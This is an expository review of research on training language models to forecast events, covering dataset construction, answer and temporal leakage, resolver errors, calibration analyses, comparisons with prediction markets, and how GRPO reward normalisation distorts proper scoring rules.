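Chandak and colleagues built their dataset, OpenForesight, from 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes supplied 44 per cent of them and the Hindustan Times 32 per cent. A language model, DeepSeek v3, drafted three questions from each article and copied the answers from its text. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the drafts and chose the best one from each article.

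| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafts | 744,963 |
| After checking that the article settles the question | 295,274 |
| After choosing the best question per article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing numeric answers | 62,279 |
| After keeping only events resolved since 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The pipeline discarded 93 per cent of the drafts. Most drafts that failed the first check were rejected because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Filtering out numeric answers removed another 88,000 questions. The remaining answers are mostly names, with people making up about 45 per cent and places 20 per cent.

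The instructions told DeepSeek not to reveal the answer, but over 40 per cent of the 157,260 selected questions contained the answer word for word in the title, background or resolution criteria. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote those passages, which fixed about 90 per cent of the cases, and a text search removed the rest.

To test whether the cleaning mattered, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaked answers improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. They suggest, but didn't test, that the first model learned shortcuts that would fail on clean questions, such as looking for the answer in the question. The 10,000 fully filtered questions all came from Forbes, so the outlet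 may also have contributed to the larger improvement.

The labels were checked by giving another model, Qwen3-32B, each question with its source article. It gave the recorded answer 95 per cent of the time. Some of the other 5 per cent are probably Qwen's mistakes, so the labels may agree with the articles more often than that. But the check can't show whether the articles were right or whether the events had happened yet.

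One sample question asks which country will host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. Its label, "Brazil", comes from a Deutsche Welle article published no later than April 2025, so it records a plan rather than an outcome. Another label gives July as the release month of a Marvel film that was due in 2025. Chandak and colleagues rejected such questions from their test set by hand, because a venue can change at the last minute. They also rejected questions with several possible answers and questions about facts that were already established. The training set had no manual review, so a model trained on it could learn that announced plans always go ahead.

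Open-ended questions have a further source of error because a program must decide whether the model's answer matches the label. Qwen3-4B, a small model, does this during training, and Llama-4-Scout does it in the tests. The two agreed on about 97 per cent of the answers to 207 validation questions, and the researchers agreed with their grading in more than 95 per cent of cases. If about 5 per cent of labels and about 5 per cent of matching decisions were wrong, up to about one reward in ten could be wrong.

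In practice, a wrong label changes fewer scores on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions. If the label for an open-ended question is the wrong person, the student's score changes only if it answered with the correct person or that same wrong person. A wrong yes/no label changes the score of almost any forecast.

### Hints in the question

Searching for the answer's text doesn't find every hint. The Ukrainian question passed this check because it never mentions Svyrydenko, although the word "new" reveals that the prime minister will change. Another of Chandak and colleagues' questions, from their validation set, asks who will give Harvard one week to produce records about its exchange visitor programme. The untrained model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, because the retrieved articles described a similar demand from her. After 800 training steps, it answered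 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and its score rose from −0.902 to 0.910. Its stated reason was that the question's background mentioned directives from the secretary of state. The improvement therefore came from a clue that the question writer had left after reading about the outcome.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a related bias in yes/no questions. News mostly covers things that happened, so questions written from it afterwards are often about events nobody would have thought to ask about in advance. The paper cites a question from a dataset by Dai and colleagues about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster who hadn't seen the news report would put the probability close to zero, but anyone who knows how the dataset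 was made would answer yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they call this judgement subjective.

They measured the problem by training DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to answer the questions without any articles. On four-option questions from the same dataset, it reached up to 80 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent for guessing. When Paleka and colleagues recreated the questions with newer models and better prompts, it still scored 55 per cent. On yes/no questions written by people for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would score 50 per cent, it reached only 55 and 59 per cent. Some of that accuracy could be legitimate, because a model can learn without any articles that certain kinds of events are rare. But a weak model that does this well on four options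 is probably relying on clues in how the questions were written.

One remedy is to add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way, so that "yes" is no longer usually correct. Paleka and colleagues consider this incomplete because the questions are still too specific. Turtel and colleagues avoid most of the problem by writing each question before they look up the result. Open-ended questions can't be biased towards "yes", but they can still presuppose that something happened, as the Ukrainian question does.

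A question written before the event can still reveal its answer if the dataset includes only resolved questions. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 receives the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved "no". Similarly, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could resolve early only if a war broke out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10 per cent of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

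A model can pick up this pattern without being given the collection date. If every training question with a distant deadline resolved early, and most asked whether something would happen, the model learns that such questions usually end in "yes". Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. That rule excludes the Sudan question until 2036, whatever happens there, and leaves fewer questions about the distant future.

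Selection also affects which subjects the questions cover. A company that closes early in 2025 soon disappears from the news, so a generator using later articles is unlikely to produce a question about its third-quarter revenue. That question would have been fair in 2024, and its answer is zero. A model trained without such cases will underestimate how often companies fail.

### Articles with later information

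Many backtests use a search engine that filters results by date. The filter relies on the date attached to a page, but the page may have changed since then. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how often such searches reveal the outcome of a question in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened, and retrieved 38,879 pages. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

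At least one page contained major later information for 71 per cent of the questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41 per cent on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo. The model's ratings matched human ones exactly for 76 per cent of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The problem was worse for older questions, presumably because their pages had had more time to change. On Google, 46 per cent of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 per cent for 2025.

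Several of the examples come from a question, opened in November 2021, on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. One search result was a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but had been updated through 2023. Another was a 2016 article that revealed nothing in its own text, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of US–Iran relations that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war more or less settled whether there would be one by 2024.

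El Lahib and colleagues also measured how the leaks affect forecasts, using 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page that revealed the answer. The Brier score of gpt-oss-120b was 0.244 with no articles, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or the answer itself. The study deliberately used the questions worst affected by leaks, and the same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.108 would overestimate the model's forecasting skill.

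A filter that reads the pages can catch some of what the date restriction misses. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a language model to look for information from after the cutoff date. The paper also limits the dates that data tools can return and blocks the sites that publish the official answers. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter, which is given each search result and the cutoff date but not the question, so it can't pass on hints about the answer.

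Ma and colleagues audited the search results that passed their filters, with people checking the findings, and found that 1.37 per cent still contained later information. A model in their tests can make four searches with five results each. If leaks were independent, a model that received all twenty results would have about a 24 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak, though many leaks would be irrelevant to its question.

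*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured how much leaked information influences a forecast. The researchers split a model's written reasoning into separate claims, looked up when each became public, and estimated how far each one moved the forecast. On 827 questions that resolved after the knowledge cutoffs of all three models tested, leaked claims carried less than 1 per cent of the weight when the models had no search. With date-restricted search, the share rose to 16.7–18.5 per cent. The models couldn't have learned these outcomes in pretraining, so the leaks came from the search results. When a supervising model checked the claims and allowed only valid ones into the final forecast, the share fell to 2.7–4.2 per cent.

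Filters can also remove misleading news that a real forecaster would have read, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose an article wrongly suggested in March that a merger would fail, and the publisher corrected it in June. A filter that detects the correction removes the whole page, including the March version. The model then sees misleading news less often in training than it will in use.

A frozen archive avoids most of these problems because it stores each article as it was when a crawler fetched it. Chandak and colleagues use the news archive of Common Crawl, which publishes monthly snapshots, and so does *Forecast-Dojo*. Dating remains a weak point, because *Forecast-Dojo* uses the publisher's date and falls back on the crawl time only where there is none. The publisher's date can be too early if someone edited the article before the crawler fetched it. The crawl time can't be too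 early, because the text already existed in that form. *Forecast-Dojo* also screens its events for leaked outcomes and allows no forecasts in the last two days before a market closes.

Even if every article in an archive is old, search results can reveal which topics later became important, because the program that ranks the articles may be newer. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and found pages about US politics ranked prominently, although the date took on its political meaning only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 also ranked the city's Institute of Virology prominently, though it became famous only during the pandemic.

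Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking articles by simple word counts or with an older search model, and accept that this may retrieve worse articles. Chandak and colleagues use a 2025 embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, even for questions about 2024. Their archive rules out later edits to articles, but the ranking could still hint at outcomes the model may have learned about in training.

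Late reporting can also leak the answer despite a careful cutoff. Chandak and colleagues set the resolution date to the earlier of the question writer's proposed date and the article's publication date, then place the cutoff one month before it. If a newspaper covers a scientific result ten weeks after its announcement, both dates can fall well after the announcement, and the model being trained may receive the announcement itself.

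For the test set, the researchers used grok-4.1-fast with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was known, and removed questions that had resolved before the test period. On average across outlets, only about 70 per cent of questions had a recorded date within a month of the one grok found. For the rest, the one-month gap could have been too short. The researchers skipped this correction for the training data because of its cost. The training articles come from other outlets, so the share of late dates may differ, but nothing in the pipeline would have removed the affected questions.

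### Errors in the recorded outcome

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured the accuracy of a resolver directly. In autumn 2025, language models with web access drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and checks by other models reduced them to 1,499. All concerned events due by 31 December, so nobody knew the answers when the models wrote them. In January 2026, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 cases in which they disagreed. About 29 per cent of the questions resolved "yes" and 71 per cent "no", and the system annulled five.

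An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and the system should have annulled the other two because the required data had not been published. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8. Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1 to 5 per cent for an earlier system that resolved questions with a different search tool.

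If the two reversed answers were random errors, they would matter little. Randomly flipping 2 per cent of labels moves a true probability of 0.30 to 0.308 and one of 0.05 to 0.068. Paleka and colleagues calculated the effect on the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a 2 per cent flip rate, a forecaster who knows every true probability scores best by keeping forecasts between about 0.04 and 0.96, because the log score heavily penalises a confident forecast on a mislabelled question.

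Two errors are too few to show whether mistakes favour one answer, but Bosse and colleagues' other observations suggest that some do. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly after their searches found no report of such additions. Checking would have required the office's own database, and current agents struggle with search forms, pages that load data after a click and long PDF documents. A lack of reports would be good evidence that the US had not attacked Greenland, but it is not good evidence that a technical listing or a call for tenders was never published.

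The question's text shows that it concerns an obscure official list, so if the resolver missed a third of additions to such lists, the student would learn to predict 0.20 for an addition with a true probability of 0.30.

When a resolver misses an event and wrongly records "no", the error is hard to notice because it resembles a real pattern. Bosse and colleagues found that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve to "no". A model trained on these questions should learn that institutions are slow, but the labels alone can't show how many of the "no" answers are correct and how many come from events that the resolver missed.

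Other mistakes are probably closer to random. An agent occasionally misreads a secondary source, and little in the student's earlier articles would predict when. Using several agents reduces these mistakes but not the errors the agents share. The two Gemini copies with identical prompts disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the differently prompted copy 100 to 102 times, so agreement between similar agents is weak evidence that they are right. The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions, and all five annulments came from Opus.

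Turtel and colleagues expect errors from their resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to act as noise, but they do not report its measured accuracy. The errors could instead bias the data toward "yes" or "no", depending on how the resolver treats a lack of news reports. News outlets seldom report that something did not happen, such as a company not announcing a merger in a given month. If the resolver treats the lack of reports as a "no", it mislabels obscure events that did happen. If it responds with low confidence, the pipeline discards the question, and too many of the remaining questions resolve "yes".

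Auditors could find out which happens by resolving a random sample by hand, including some of the discarded questions. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study took 13 minutes per question on average, with help from AI. At that pace, resolving 500 questions would take about 108 hours and would be enough to measure a 5 per cent error rate to within about two percentage points.

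## Training experiments scored on past events

Most published attempts to train a language model on resolved questions have improved its forecasts of other past events. The gains look large compared with the untrained model, but smaller compared with a prediction market or a simple correction of the untrained model's probabilities.

### Learning from reasoning that beat the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used outcomes to choose training examples. They collected yes/no questions from five forecasting sites, using 3,762 for training, 840 for tuning their system and 914 for testing. Every test question opened after 1 June 2023, which was later than their models' knowledge cutoffs. Without news articles, most of the 14 language models tested did about as well as answering 50 per cent every time, which gives a Brier score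 of 0.25. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, and the crowd's combined forecast scored 0.149.

Their system searches for news, summarises the articles, and combines six forecasts from language models. To collect training examples, they ran it on the training questions, varying the articles and instructions, and got 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning. They kept the 13,253 forecasts that scored better than the crowd's and lay within 15 percentage points of it. They then trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent examples to reproduce the reasoning and a probability halfway between the selected forecast and the crowd's.

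Selecting examples this way rewards luck as well as skill. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 0.3 is correct and the candidate forecasts are spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.45. If the event happens, only forecasts above 0.3 are kept, and they average 0.375. If it doesn't, the kept forecasts average 0.225. Over many such questions, the kept forecasts average 0.27, so a model trained on them would be slightly too confident that the event won't happen. Averaging them with the crowd's forecast raises the average training target to 0.285. Halawi and colleagues added the 15-point limit and the averaging because they expected selection by outcome to cause overconfidence.

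The full system scored 0.179 on the test questions. It scored 0.186 with the original GPT-4 instead of the trained one, and 0.206 with the original GPT-4 and no articles. The articles improved the score by 0.020 and the training improved it by 0.007. Each score has a standard error of 0.002 to 0.003. Halawi and colleagues say these standard errors are probably too low because the calculation treats related forecasts as independent.

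The system did beat the crowd on the questions where the crowd was least certain, with forecasts between 0.3 and 0.7. It scored 0.238 on these and the crowd scored 0.240, but neither was much better than always answering 0.5.

### Training on the outcome itself

Later studies used reinforcement learning, rewarding each forecast according to the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket. A second experiment added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. Each question came with news headlines from before a randomly chosen prediction time. The model was trained on the questions in chronological order and only once, because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes.

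The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. Their prediction times were all after the last training question had resolved. The researchers also removed questions whose scheduled closing date was still in the future, and those for which OpenAI's o3 model found later information in the headlines.

The trained model scored 0.190, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.178 to 0.203. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts, and the paper lists no seven-forecast score for the untrained model or o1. A second model, trained with a variant of GRPO, scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

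Combining forecasts probably explains little of the gain. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from an untrained Qwen3-32B. This improved its score from 0.247 to 0.239 on one test set and worsened it from 0.243 to 0.248 on another. Training the same model on 5,120 generated questions helped much more, as the table shows.

| Test questions | Untrained model | Trained model | Other language model | Market or crowd |
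|---|---|---|---|---|
| 914 from five forecasting sites | 0.186 | 0.179 | not listed | 0.149 |
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | not compared |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) | not compared |

The scores are comparable only within a row. In the study by Halawi and colleagues, for example, the crowd scored 0.104 on questions from Metaculus and 0.200 on questions from Manifold.

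The largest gain in the table, 0.068 on the Metaculus questions, started from a very weak baseline. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.247, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. Its log score of −0.72 was worse than the −0.69 it would have received for always answering 0.5.

A more demanding comparison is a forecast that always gives the base rate, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes". If 23 per cent of the 293 Metaculus questions resolved "yes", answering 0.23 every time would have scored 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18, the same as the trained model. The paper's comparison includes neither this forecast nor the crowd forecast that Metaculus publishes.

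### A score relative to the base rate

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". The test questions came from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems held in the second quarter of 2025. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8 points, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the comparison.

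The points come from a rescaled log score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A forecast of 0.5 scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of 0.8 scores about 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Because most of these questions resolve "no", a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions can earn points by giving them all a low probability. In the previous quarter's tournament, 18.8 per cent of questions resolved "yes". Giving that probability to every question in the test would have scored 22.3, which implies that about 23 per cent of the test questions resolved "yes".

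The model therefore scored 16.3 points above the base rate before training and 23.5 above it afterwards. Each average score can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true outcomes, which was 0.58 for the base rate forecast, 0.65 for the untrained model and 0.69 for the trained one.

Much of the model's ability came from the research and the tool that Mantic gave it. Mantic's search agents had collected research on each question before training. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might occur, and the tool turned them into a probability. Without the research and the tool, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with both.

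The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so many of them concern events after the test period, which weakens this backtest. Research collected for a December question could mention how an event in May turned out, and the model might retain some of that from training. Turtel and colleagues prevented this in the Polymarket study by placing every test question after the training period. Mantic also chose the spring tournament over a more recent autumn one because the autumn questions separated strong forecasters from weak ones less well. That is a reasonable way to get a sensitive test, but it doesn't show how the trained model would do on the autumn questions.

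### Answers that are not yes or no

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their 52,183 open-ended questions and about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus to produce OpenForecaster 8B. The main test has 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that supplied none of the training articles. All the models compared received the same retrieved passages.

OpenForecaster 8B beat gpt-oss-120b, a model with 15 times as many parameters, on Chandak and colleagues' score for open-ended answers. It also named the right answer more often than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, but less often than several other large models. Training on the same data raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 25 percentage points. Chandak and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the model's poor initial performance, since its developers had not already trained it with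 reinforcement learning.

They also tested the models on 86 yes/no and multiple-choice questions from July and August 2025 in FutureX, an external forecasting benchmark. OpenForecaster 8B had the highest accuracy by a large margin and was close to the best on the Brier score. With only 86 questions, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about ten points on either side. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster 8B beat larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 but did clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b.

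Training has to include the type of question the model will be tested on. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions, another on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, and a third on 10,000 of each. The second and third models improved on Metaculus's yes/no questions, but the first did not. Training only on yes/no questions barely improved open-ended answers.

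### Better probabilities or better judgement

A model can improve its Brier score through better calibration or better discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Murphy's decomposition of the score measures calibration as reliability and discrimination as resolution.

Calibration is much easier to improve. Levy found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a probability between 60 and 70 per cent in a fifth of its forecasts, and that those events happened only about half the time. Anyone with a few hundred resolved questions could replace those forecasts with 50 per cent, which would improve the model's score without teaching it anything about the world.

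The usual method for such corrections is Platt scaling. It converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the result by a number a, adds a number b, and converts back to a probability. A developer chooses a and b to fit a set of resolved questions. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.55 and a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.23. Adding b lets the correction account for a low base rate. If a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the correction can't improve discrimination.

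None of the forecasting studies above reports comparing training with a fitted correction to the untrained model's forecasts, but their published figures allow an estimate of the correction's effect. An ideal correction would lower the Brier score by roughly the mean squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The studies report the ECE, which is the mean absolute gap. The mean of the squares is never less than the square of the mean, so the squared ECE is a minimum for the reduction. On the Metaculus questions, the untrained Qwen3-32B had an ECE of 0.218, so an ideal correction would have lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to about 0.200 or lower.

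| Test questions | Model | Brier score | ECE | Estimated Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| 500 generated from news | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.213 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.194 |
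| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.197 |
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.207 |
| | 14B model, trained | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.186 |
| | o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 0.193 |

By this estimate, correcting the calibration of both versions of Qwen3-32B would shrink the benefit of training from 0.068 to 0.032 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.045 to 0.019 on the generated ones. More than half of the gain therefore came from better calibration. The trained model's lead over Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger, would nearly disappear, falling to 0.007 and 0.003. On Polymarket the untrained model was already fairly well calibrated, and 0.021 of the 0.025 gain would remain. The gain there seems to have come from better discrimination, with some help from combining seven forecasts.

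The estimates are rough. A correction would achieve more than the table's estimates if the gaps differ between bins, but a small test set exaggerates the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 on 293 questions divided evenly among ten bins, because each bin would contain only about 29 outcomes. A real correction would also have to be fitted on other questions, which might have a different base rate.

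A similar calculation works for the open-ended questions. Suppose a model is right on a share s of questions and always reports a probability of q. Its expected score under the rule of Chandak and colleagues is 2sq − q², which is highest at q = s and then equals s². In the comparison of training sets, training on open-ended questions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 207 validation questions from 19.3 to 22.4 per cent, or about six more correct answers. Its score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. But the untrained model could have scored 0.193², or 0.037, by keeping its answers and giving each a probability of 19.3 per cent, so about half of the gain was available without training. The trained model's score is above 0.224², or 0.050, so it must have given higher probabilities, on average, to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

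### Studies that corrected the probabilities

The closest direct test used a different task, judging scientific evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to four untrained and three trained models, fitting the parameters a and b separately for each model and scientific field. Scaling lowered the untrained models' Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 and the trained models' by only 0.001 to 0.007, which removed most of the untrained models' disadvantage.

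The paper also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. The correction changed it by at most 0.003, so the untrained models had already ranked the cases about as well, and only their probabilities were wrong. Because fitting the correction required labelled examples from the same field, the paper treats these results as an upper limit on what a correction could do.

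A correction that isn't fitted to the model can make forecasts worse. Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50 per cent, so one common correction multiplies the log-odds by √3, which moves a forecast of 0.7 to 0.81. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), this worsened the average Brier score of a group of forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542. DeepSeek-R1 was already overconfident in Levy's data, and the same correction would have made it more so.

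Halawi and colleagues tried two other standard corrections on their system, and neither helped. The system was already well calibrated, though slightly underconfident. It rarely forecast probabilities close to zero, and they suspected that GPT-4's safety training had made it reluctant to give extreme ones. When a system is already well calibrated, further improvement has to come mainly from better information or better judgement.

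### Comparisons with prediction markets

The market or crowd did better than the trained model wherever these studies compared them on the full test set. On the 1,265 Polymarket questions, the market price at the time of prediction scored 0.151 and the trained model scored 0.190, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Training closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Some of the remaining gap may be due to missing information, because the model received only headlines, while traders can read whole articles and draw on their own knowledge.

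A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add information to the market's forecast. When Halawi and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight, the Brier score improved from 0.149 to 0.146. Mantic found a similar benefit from combining models. The best five-forecast combination it tried used two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

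In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues simulated bets on Polymarket. For each question, they bought one share of "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, adding a cent to each purchase for costs. The trained model made $52 on $433 of purchases, a return of about 12 per cent, while o1 made $39. Almost all the profit came from questions with a market price between 40 and 60 per cent, where the bets succeeded 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions with prices closer to 0 or 100 per cent, the model did no better than chance.

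The untrained model also made a profit, which suggests that some prices were easy to beat, perhaps because few people traded in those markets and the last quoted price was out of date. A real trader might not have been able to buy at that price. The researchers excluded only markets with no trading at all, and they caution that the simulation doesn't estimate what the model would earn in financial markets.

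### Searching for evidence during training

All the models above received their articles from a separate system, so training could not improve their searches. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the student model search during training. It used 2,113 Polymarket questions and a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and filtered the search results to remove information from after the forecast date. *AlphaBet*, another paper from October 2026, also rewards a forecasting agent with the Brier score, but has the agent forecast each question on several dates.

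On 265 test questions, the model trained by Afifi and colleagues scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. The paper describes the trained model as finishing ahead of every frontier model tested. On the 104 questions with a market price between 0.3 and 0.7, the trained model scored 0.274 and the market 0.232. The researchers had excluded questions with prices below 0.10 or above 0.90, which made the test harder for both the models and the market.

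The 0.002 difference from Opus is too small to mean much. Judging from the interval in the earlier Polymarket study, a Brier score on 265 questions is uncertain by roughly ±0.027. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but not enough to tell whether a difference this small is real.

Training brought clearer improvements on other measures. The ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79 per cent to almost 100. The model also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to use evidence with more discipline. Another explanation is that the filter blocked so many results that searching rarely helped.

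One of their examples supports the second explanation. The model had to predict, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the pages the model tried to open, and its second search returned only an August 2024 article about the coming US election. The model then reasoned about Trump's campaign positions and what he might do if he won. It forecast 0.20 and the meeting didn't happen, so it earned a good Brier score of 0.04. A forecast of 0.20 based on current news would have earned the same score.

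When Afifi and colleagues gave the models the market price, their scores moved close to the market's, to between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat it. Withholding the price worsened the larger models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the 35-billion-parameter model's by about 0.04, several times any effect of training that they measured. How a trained model compares with others therefore depends heavily on whether it, or its competitors, have the price.

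### Who has repeated the results

Much of the positive evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Lightning Rod Labs employs the Polymarket study's lead authors and everyone who wrote *Future-as-Label*, and both papers use its method for generating questions. Mantic builds forecasting systems. It trained its model on a service provided by Thinking Machines, which also published the results. Afifi and colleagues also work for a company.

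The best support from outside these companies comes from Chandak and colleagues, who work at research institutes and published their data, code and models. Training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold improved its accuracy and Brier score on Metaculus questions. But the training questions went back five years, so the model had probably read about many of the events in pretraining and could have learned partly to recall outcomes.

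In Levy's experiments at Oxford, by contrast, models trained on outcomes settled on 50 per cent for every question. He blamed noise in the outcomes, but the old Wikipedia articles his models relied on may also have contained too little information to justify any other answer. Turtel and colleagues used different training rules and supplied headlines for every question, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

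An outsider could check some of the company results without training a model. The 1,265 Polymarket questions are public, along with the headlines, the trained model's forecasts and the outcomes. The outsider could fit a correction to the untrained model on some of the questions, test it on the rest, and see how much of the 0.025 gain remains. They could also calculate how a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored.

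## Controlled comparisons of rewards and training procedures

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can't show which part of the training helped. A few studies change only one part of the training at a time. Their clearest finding is that a proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts when GRPO, in its original form, divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group.

### What the division does to a forecast

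In GRPO's original form, the training signal for an answer with score r is

(r − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that subtracting the group's average reward leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and only shortens it, by a quarter in a group of four.

Dividing by the spread of the rewards keeps updates at a steady size and does little harm when the model trains on mathematics problems. Each problem has one right answer, so the division multiplies the whole update for that problem by a single number. This changes how much the model learns from the problem, but not which answer training favours. For a question about an event, however, the spread of the rewards depends on which outcome occurred.

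Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the student's four forecasts are 0.75, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.85. The reward is the negative Brier score. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.015 if the event happens and 0.061, four times as large, if it doesn't. The table shows each forecast's distance from the group average and its average signal over many such events.

| Forecast | Distance if the event happens | Distance if it doesn't | Average signal without division | Average signal with division |
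|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.021 | +0.079 | −0.001 | −0.84 |
| 0.78 | −0.007 | +0.033 | +0.001 | −0.26 |
| 0.82 | +0.009 | −0.031 | +0.001 | +0.37 |
| 0.85 | +0.019 | −0.081 | −0.001 | +0.73 |

Without the division, training slightly favours the two forecasts nearest to 0.8, as it should. With the division, it strongly favours 0.85. That forecast normally earns a small gain when the event happens and a much larger loss when it doesn't. The division makes the gain and the loss about the same size, and the gain occurs four times as often because the event happens 80% of the time.

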